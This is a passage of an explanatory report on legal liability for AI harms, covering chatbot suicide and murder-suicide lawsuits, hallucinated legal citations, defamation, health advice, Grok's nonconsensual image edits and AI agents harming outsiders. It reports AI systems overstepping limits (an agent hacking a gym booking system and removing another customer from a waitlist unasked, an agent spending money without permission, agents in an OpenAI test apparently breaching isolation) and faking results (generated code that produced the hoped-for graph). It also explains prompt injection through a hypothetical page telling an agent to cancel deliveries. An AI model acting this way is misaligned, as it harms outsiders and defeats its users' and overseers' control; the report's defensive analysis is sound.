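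The argument is weaker for chatbots than it was for Prodigy. Dropping safety training would gain a chatbot's maker little immunity, because the chatbot would still write its own text, whereas an unmoderated message board carries other people's posts. Courts also usually ask whether a service contributed to what made the content unlawful, and training a model to withhold suicide methods does not contribute to that. In a negligence case, a company that dropped the training would lose its best evidence of reasonable care.

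Liability could also discourage safety work by penalising companies for what they know. A company that scans conversations for danger creates a record of every warning it failed to act on, so it could choose to monitor less. Courts reduce this incentive by asking what a company should have known, and legislatures could reduce it further by requiring monitoring. Immunity under Section 230 would be a poor remedy because it would also protect companies that did no monitoring.

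### Whom must the company protect?

The maker of a product ordinarily owes a duty of care to the people who use it, so duty is rarely the hardest question when the victim was a user. Duty is much harder to establish when a user hurts someone else, because US law does not usually require anyone to control a stranger.

A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

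OpenAI treats the case as a failure to warn about another person's crime. Liability for that requires knowledge or a special relationship, like the one between therapist and patient in *Tarasoff*. The plaintiff instead argues that ChatGPT's own replies were wrongful because they encouraged an attack. If they did, the company's lack of knowledge matters less, because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product without knowing who will be hurt. If ChatGPT merely answered factual questions that any search engine would answer, OpenAI's account fits better.

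The Tumbler Ridge suits differ from that case mainly in what the defendant knew. Families of people injured and killed there filed seven federal suits in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging both negligence and a dangerously defective product, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's staff had already banned the killer's account, so the company can hardly argue that it knew nothing, but it can still argue that what it knew was too vague to create a duty to call the police. The stalking victim Jane Doe has a stronger argument on this point than either set of plaintiffs, because she wrote to the company and named the man.

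Institutions that pay to deal with the effects of a harm may have less chance of suing successfully. A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A school that hired counsellors because its pupils had become dependent on chatbots could face the same objection.

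### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT as a confidant and it gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used (Los Angeles Times (2025)). Their claims include wrongful death, negligence, and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the parents treat the chatbot as a consumer product throughout their claims.

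OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the teenager's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent.

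The figure of 100 could help either side. It shows that the safeguard worked many times, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected a teenager in danger and continued the conversation, which is what his parents complain about. The terms of use are a weaker defence. Misuse normally excuses a manufacturer only when it was unforeseeable, and that is hard to argue given OpenAI's own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

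A victim's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat the claim. In California, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one, and a company can be liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own independent act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's negligence. Modern courts make exceptions, for example when the risk of suicide is what made the conduct negligent.

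A death after heavy use of ChatGPT is, on its own, weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. Lawyers for the first plaintiffs cite 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, a group of that size would have roughly 9,500 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, though the true figure depends on users' ages and health. The 33 suits in San Francisco cannot show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, nor can OpenAI's figures rule that out.

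The family does have the transcript. It gives the time of each message and lets experts compare the user's state before and after, whereas most cases about a drug or a car have no minute-by-minute record of what happened. A jury would still have to guess what the user would have done without the chatbot.

The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, would test causation differently. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark existential ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that he expressed suicidal thoughts only later (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the logs support this account, OpenAI could not point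 to a long history of risk, as it does in the Raine case. Mathias died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so his last conversations were presumably with a newer model. If so, OpenAI could not blame the problem on one old version.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California courts can assign similar suits from different counties to one judge, who manages the evidence and legal arguments for all of them. In November 2025, plaintiffs asked for this in eight ChatGPT cases. Five concerned deaths, including those of two minors, and three came from people who survived. All eight alleged the same defects, including human-like mannerisms, heightened flattery and a memory that stored intimate details. Most of the cases centre on GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

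OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, but the Raines and the bank representing a murdered woman's estate opposed it. The court granted it on 3 February 2026 and coordinated 12 cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number JCCP 5431. It also paused new disputes over the pleadings, and motions about evidence, until a judge took charge. Coordination delays families with early cases and lets a company avoid arguing the same point in several courts.

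Judge Ethan Schulman took over the proceeding. On 4 August, almost a year after the Raines sued, he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33 cases. OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argued that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety were defects in a product. The court appears not to have ruled on the question or set a trial date.

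Two deaths in one family led to one lawsuit inside the proceeding and another outside it. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). His estate sued OpenAI in federal court less than three weeks later, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

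OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case while the state court dealt with the mother's. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal court to defer to a parallel state case. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

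The ruling decided only which court should act and when, so it does not indicate who will win. As a result, OpenAI may face two different answers to the product question about the same conversations. Adams's estate also has an argument that her son's lacks, because she never agreed to any terms of use and no warning on his screen could have protected her.

### Why states sue over safety claims

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection and privacy laws, alleging that the company had exposed children to harm while presenting its app as harmless entertainment. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

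The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis, especially to parents, that its products were safe. Their examples include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about the testing of autonomous agents, which California sued over separately in November.

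These claims would not require a state suing OpenAI to prove why a particular teenager died, which is the hardest part of Raine's case. If the pharmacy advertised that a pharmacist checks every answer from its assistant, and no pharmacist did, a state could show that the statement was false and likely to mislead customers without proving that anyone took a wrong dose. Against OpenAI, a state would need to show what the company told parents, what it had learned from its tests and staff, and whether the difference mattered to the people who relied on it. Most of that evidence is in company documents.

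This approach may fail when a statement is as vague as "trustworthy and reliable", because courts tolerate a good deal of boasting in advertisements. An age rating is specific enough to check. Section 230 can also defeat a claim about safety statements. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite many scam apps, though the plaintiffs may amend it (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Google had a stronger argument for immunity than OpenAI would, because third parties had made the apps.

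A state's suit would not usually compensate a family, but it can lead to a court order that changes the product for everyone, which one family's claim for damages cannot easily do. Florida and the eight other states have sued OpenAI in nine courts under their own laws, so OpenAI could win in Iowa and still have to change its marketing to parents because of a judgment in Montana.

### The social media verdict of March 2026

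No jury has yet reached a verdict in the San Francisco cases, so lawyers on both sides look to a verdict in a social media case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, and the judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

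In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the judge dismissed the strict product liability claims but allowed negligence claims about the platforms' design. The plaintiff therefore won her case without any ruling that social media is a product. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines could still try to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

The comparison is less helpful on other points. Other users had created most of what she saw, so to avoid Section 230 her lawyers had to blame features such as endless scrolling rather than the content. Families suing OpenAI can blame the chatbot's words, which makes Section 230 less of an obstacle but invites a stronger free speech defence. She had also survived and could describe how the platforms affected her. In a case about a suicide, the jury has only the chat log and other people's memories, and it must decide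 whether the death was the victim's own act.

The sums at stake are small compared with the companies' revenues. If each of the 33 coordinated cases ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $198 million, which OpenAI could afford. A stream of further claims would cost more. A finding that ChatGPT's current design is defective might also cost more, because every user harmed later could cite it.

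## Who answers for false statements, bad advice and fake images?

The lawsuits over suicides mostly concern weeks or months of conversation, but a false statement can cause harm in a single reply. An airline's chatbot may misstate a refund rule, or ChatGPT may falsely accuse a stranger of embezzlement. So far, liability has depended more on who relied on the answer and how easily they could have checked it than on how wrong it was.

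### Why models make things up

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Patterns that appear millions of times in its training text, such as the format of a court citation or the tone of a doctor's letter, are learned much more reliably than a fact that may appear only once or twice, such as the page on which a judgment begins. The model can fill in details it hasn't learned, and the answer reads just as well as if it had learned them. A lawyer who asks for a precedent can therefore get two believable party names, a volume number and a year, all perfectly formatted, for a case that never existed.

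Later training can make this worse by rewarding guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues compare most AI benchmarks to an exam that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead lost three marks, a model with probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) on average by answering. That is above zero only if p is more than 75%, so below that the model would do better to decline.

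OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that models had hallucination rates of 22% to 94%. These figures appear to come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark in which Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without letting them search the web. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right, got 20 wrong and declined 20 would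 have a rate of 50%, although only 20 of its replies were false. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models make errors in everyday use, but they are good evidence that developers differ widely in how well they train models to abstain.

### Retrieval, citation checks and warnings

A deployer can reduce errors through retrieval, as OWASP recommends, by having the model draw its answers from trusted documents. This works well when the answer is on one page, like the pharmacy's returns policy, but less well when the collection is large and the question is subtle. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval and found hallucinations in 17 to 33% of the answers. Newer tools may do better.

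Some of those errors involved real cases that did not support what the tool had written. A program can quickly check whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading the judgment. A second model can do this, though it may misread the same passage.

Warnings are the easiest remedy to provide. A company can put a line under the chat box telling users to check important information, but this does not change the answer and leaves the checking to the user.

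For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a large US research university between May and September 2025. Thirty-five had encountered invented output, and 31 checked answers outside the model. Twelve compared answers from several models, which is a weaker check because different models can share an error. The students treated hallucinations as a routine nuisance.

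A few errors were harder to dismiss. One student used a model to write code for a graph and later noticed that the graph stayed the same whatever data went in. The code contained a function that generated the result the student had hoped to see. A model told another student to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. A third student stopped using models to find research papers because weeding out the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

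A chatbot saves time only if prompting it, checking its answer and fixing its mistakes take less time than the old method. Because the user does the checking, the developer has less reason to reduce it.

Viana and colleagues say workloads and competition coerced the students into continuing to use the tools. "Pressured" fits their evidence better, since 22 students had stopped using the tools for particular tasks and one did not use them at all. The interviews also all come from one university, and the study counted how many students mentioned a problem, not how often it happened. But graduate students are trained to doubt a source and usually know where to find a better one, while a father asking about a medicine dose at midnight may have neither advantage.

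### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have begun to decide when the user's failure to check excuses the company.

| Who relied on the statement or was hurt by it | Leading example | Who has borne the cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of a company with a chatbot | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | The company |
| A lawyer who filed invented citations | *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | The lawyer, and to some extent the opponent and the court |
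| A person whom a chatbot defamed | *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | The person defamed |
| A patient who followed health advice | *Winters v. OpenAI* (filed 2026) | The patient, unless the suit succeeds |

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, flew, and applied. Air Canada refused to pay and offered a C$200 coupon.

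British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove ordinary negligence and also show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal found this "remarkable" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

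The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably did not run on a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply to any automated reply. More importantly, the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also gave it little evidence about how the chatbot worked or what care the airline had taken, so a company with good test records might do better.

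The award is also too small to change much by itself. If one misled customer in 50 brought a claim, awards of this size would cost a company about C$16 per error. The bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award did.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Unlike customers, who may trust an airline's website, lawyers have to read the cases they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then defended the citations when the other side could not find the decisions. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI itself, but US federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing.

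The fines have since grown. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. Some courts have removed lawyers from cases. Reported errors in a bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that large firms make the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material in filings. It held 509 cases in early November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total must now be considerably higher. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so, like the incident databases, it grows with both use and scrutiny.

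Opposing parties and courts also bear some of the burden. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing evidence disputes wrote that invented legal authorities had persuaded him until he looked them up and found they did not exist. He ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs.

Sanctions are unusually well suited to lawyers who cite invented cases, because a lawyer can check a citation in minutes and has a professional duty to do so. They are less effective for litigants without lawyers, who may have no access to a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

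### When a chatbot defames someone

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but later produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with that lawsuit, sued OpenAI.

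A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for several independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the contradictions in its replies. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that it was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since the company worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. The judge also rejected the argument that releasing a model that makes mistakes is negligent in itself. Finally, Walters conceded that he had lost nothing.

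The ruling gives OpenAI only limited protection in future cases, because the only known reader of the statement did not believe it. If an employer believed a similar accusation and rejected a job applicant because of it, the applicant would be able to show both that a reader believed the statement and that it caused a loss.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* comes closer to that situation. The Minnesota solar company alleges that customers cancelled contracts because Google's AI summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Google could still win if Wolf River cannot show that Google was careless, but it could hardly argue that nobody was misled.

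A case can also be stronger if the plaintiff had already told the company about the false statements. The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot kept linking him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol months after he had complained. He sued in April 2025. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google over other false statements. Google's main public response was that a determined user can get any chatbot to produce something misleading, which is a fair point when only the plaintiff has seen the statement. By the end of 2025, neither suit against Google had reached a jury.

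A false statement is harder to correct in a model than in a newspaper. The developer can block a person's name, but this also blocks true statements about that person and anyone who shares the name. Retraining may remove one version of a false statement and leave another.

### Health advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. Law360 reports in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

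In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A third suit concerns advice on mental health treatment (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

All three suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, but this may help the plaintiffs less than it seems to. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not prove that the treatment was careless. New York later changed the rule by statute, and California's courts can decide the question for themselves. The accusation may also be too broad. If every personal answer about health counted as practising medicine, chatbots would have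 to refuse questions that they can answer usefully, as the filters in Li's medical study did.

It would be better to distinguish general information from instructions for a particular patient. By that test, the epilepsy suit looks stronger than the Winters suit, provided the chat logs match the complaint. A tapering schedule sets how much medicine a patient takes and when, and doctors know that withdrawing anti-seizure medicine can be dangerous. OpenAI could have trained the model to refer users who ask for such a schedule to the doctor who prescribed the drug.

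Causation may be harder to prove in the same case, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine. In the Winters case, the question is whether earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism or made it less severe. Medical experts often address this kind of question in suits over delayed diagnosis.

### Grok's pictures of real people

A patient can at least ask a doctor before following a chatbot's advice, but a woman whose photograph Grok alters has no similar safeguard and may not know that the picture exists.

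From December 2024, paying users of X could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit an image, which it would publish as a reply. X opened image generation to all users a year later, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Prompts such as "Remove her clothes" soon became common. One South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version.

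Estimates of the total run into the millions. One study put it at 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to a court order quoted in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). A class action complaint reported by the ABA Journal alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that 41 to 65% of them had sexualised content, which comes to between 1.8 and 2.9 million. These totals do not separate images of real people from those of invented ones.

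Those percentages also weaken a common defence of light filtering, that most alarms are false when harmful requests are rare. Harmful requests were not rare here, and if half of all images were sexualised, a filter that caught 84% of them and wrongly blocked 5% of the rest would be right in about 94% of the cases it blocked. xAI could have blocked most of these pictures without annoying many legitimate users.

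xAI limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, after a global backlash that the San Mateo Daily Journal described, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who later tested the chatbot still got sexualised pictures from many of their prompts, even when they wrote that the person shown had not consented.

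Regulators acted quickly but have reached few final decisions. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and California's attorney general, Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. In November two more state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. They allege that Grok's design choices, including a "spicy mode", led to the spread of child sexual abuse material and other nonconsensual intimate images (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)).

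xAI has tried to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The person who types such a request certainly deserves blame. But suing users one at a time cannot keep up with a tool that makes 190 sexualised images a minute, and xAI could have stopped all of them at once.

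### St. Clair v. X.AI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok altered a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, and that other images showed her as an adult in sexualised poses. One put her, a Jewish woman, in a bikini covered with swastikas. She says xAI failed to take the images down after she asked it to, publicly and privately (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)).

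Her suit names only the company, not the users who typed the prompts. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) explains that the suit combines ordinary product liability claims with claims for invasion of privacy and deliberately inflicted distress. The design claim looks promising because she can identify a specific feature, the public editing of strangers' photos, and a safer alternative that X announced the day before she sued.

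Much of the dispute has been over which court should hear it. Since 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, although the company's headquarters is in another district. Fortune (2026) notes that Republican presidents appointed 10 of that court's 11 active judges. xAI sued St. Clair there for breaking the terms by suing in New York, and she called its suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*, 2026). In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of St. Clair's case to Texas while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

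A judge in San José declined to pause a proposed class action by four other people or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). One of the four, whose father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, is not alleged to have used X.

### The 48-hour rule

The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements.

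The removal rule was not yet in force in January 2026. Even if it had been, it would have left many of Grok's victims without a remedy, because the Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, and a picture that puts a woman in a bikini usually falls outside it.

Even for the images it covers, the rule works better against a former partner who posts one private photo than against a system that produces pictures on request. Removal comes after the harm, because the victim must first discover the picture, and by then colleagues or classmates may have seen and saved it. A slightly altered copy no longer counts as identical. At 190 images a minute, Grok would have made about 547,000 more within the 48 hours that a platform has to remove one.

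Minnesota acted earlier, with a law that bans companies from offering tools that "nudify" pictures of people. The law passed with one vote against and sets fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect and more than two months after its enactment. The court took the delay as a sign that the company did not really fear irreparable harm, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

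Judge Donovan Frank left the law in force while the case continues, but has not decided whether it violates the First Amendment. Klasfeld reports that the US Justice Department supports xAI and that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota thinks some of the wording goes too far. A company that faces such large fines has reason to refuse borderline requests, including harmless ones. Those refusals seem acceptable for this particular harm, since few people urgently need software that digitally undresses others.

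### Do disclaimers protect companies?

A disclaimer can protect a company by changing what a reader reasonably believes. In the Walters case, Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he wanted summarised, so he had a specific reason to distrust the summary. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy, but this did not help the airline because nothing in the chatbot's reply suggested that it might be wrong.

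OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor falls between the two. It helps OpenAI defend against a claim of failure to warn, but it helps less against a claim of defective design, because US courts generally do not let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger. The statement is weaker still if ChatGPT then writes a patient's medication schedule, because that detailed plan contradicts the general caution.

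Disclaimers in the terms of service work only if the user agreed to the terms. In October 2026 a California federal court refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a man who said xAI had tricked him into a subscription that renewed automatically. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the notice of the terms was at the bottom of the sign-up screen, below the button he clicked, so he had no reason to read that far. The same district had rejected Grok's terms in August. Goldman thinks that ruling was correct but that xAI could easily have avoided the problem (*Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, 2026). A week before the October ruling, a New York judge enforced X's terms against a user who had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up.

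Those rulings concerned where and how to hear a dispute, but a company relying on a disclaimer in its terms would face the same question of whether users had notice of it. The company could solve most of that problem by making users tick a box to accept the terms. That would not bind the woman in San José who is not alleged to use X, or Wolf River's owners, who were not party to their customers' searches.

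## Who is responsible when an AI agent harms an outsider?

In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that an AI agent had hacked a gym's booking system. Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, had asked the agent to get him into a popular morning class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks for its user, running on Anthropic's model Claude. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the software normally allowed. It then removed another customer from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

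That customer lost very little but could not have prevented it. The women whose photos Grok altered could not have prevented the harm either, but there a user had asked for the harmful result. In the gym case, nobody had, so everyone involved can blame somebody else. Andrew chose the task and gave the agent access. OpenClaw's developers decided which steps needed his approval, and Anthropic trained the model. The gym's booking software had a security gap that many small businesses share, according to *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026).

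Several companies can be involved when an agent harms an outsider. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* considers a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's computers and harms another company. The model's developer may not know the agent exists, and the cloud provider may know only that a customer is renting its computers.

### Five safeguards for agents

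Developers and deployers can limit what an agent does in several ways.

| Safeguard | How it could have worked at the gym | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can book for Andrew but cannot touch other people's bookings | A flaw in the gym's software may allow more than the account should |
| Confirmation before risky steps | Andrew must approve each payment or cancellation | The system may not recognise a step as risky, and people stop reading frequent requests |
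| Isolation | The agent runs in a sandbox that can reach only the booking page | Most useful tasks need some outside access |
| Logs | A record shows each action and what prompted it | They prevent nothing unless someone checks them during the task |
| Stop control | Andrew can halt the agent partway through | He has to notice the problem in time |

Confirmation steps have failed. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on liability for agents, notes that OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any irreversible step. But the reporter had logged it into a grocery account that held his payment details. If he had first removed his card from the account, Operator could not have bought anything, even without the confirmation step.

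A limit that ordinary software enforces is generally more reliable than one that depends on the model's judgement. It also covers actions that don't pass through a message filter like Uber's.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as text in the same input. Developers train models to put the user's wishes first, but models don't reliably distinguish instructions from material they are only supposed to read. Someone who controls a page can therefore add instructions for visiting agents, sometimes hidden from people, and an agent may follow them.

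Suppose the pharmacy chain uses an agent to arrange refrigerated deliveries through a booking system it shares with local clinics. Someone hides an instruction in a courier's web page telling agents to cancel the next day's bookings. The pharmacy's agent visits the page to compare prices, follows the instruction and cancels a clinic's delivery along with the pharmacy's own. Vaccines worth $100,000 spoil. The clinic has never used the agent, and nobody can identify who wrote the instruction.

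Training and filters can make agents harder to mislead, but a deployer should assume that some hidden instructions will work. An agent that reads unfamiliar pages should therefore not also be able to cancel deliveries without approval. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

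The pharmacy would have difficulty arguing in court that it had no reason to expect such an attack, because prompt injection is the first item on OWASP's list.

### Microsoft's comparison with insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

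The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit the damage that an employee can do. A new accountant may prepare a payment but need a colleague to approve it, and loses access when the job ends. These rules don't depend on knowing whether the accountant is honest, so a company can apply them to a model without settling whether the model is aligned. Microsoft sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice seems sound. It is less helpful on scale, because a model, unlike an accountant, can be copied hundreds of times overnight.

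An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause at work, even if it supervised them well. If a model is like an employee, an injured outsider might argue that the company that runs it should pay on the same basis. US law doesn't currently impose that liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. The clinic would therefore normally have to prove that some company was careless or that a product was defective.

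### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents harming an outsider began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a very difficult cybersecurity problem, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had left out the filters that normally prevent customers from using its models for hacking. It meant each agent to work alone in an environment without internet access.

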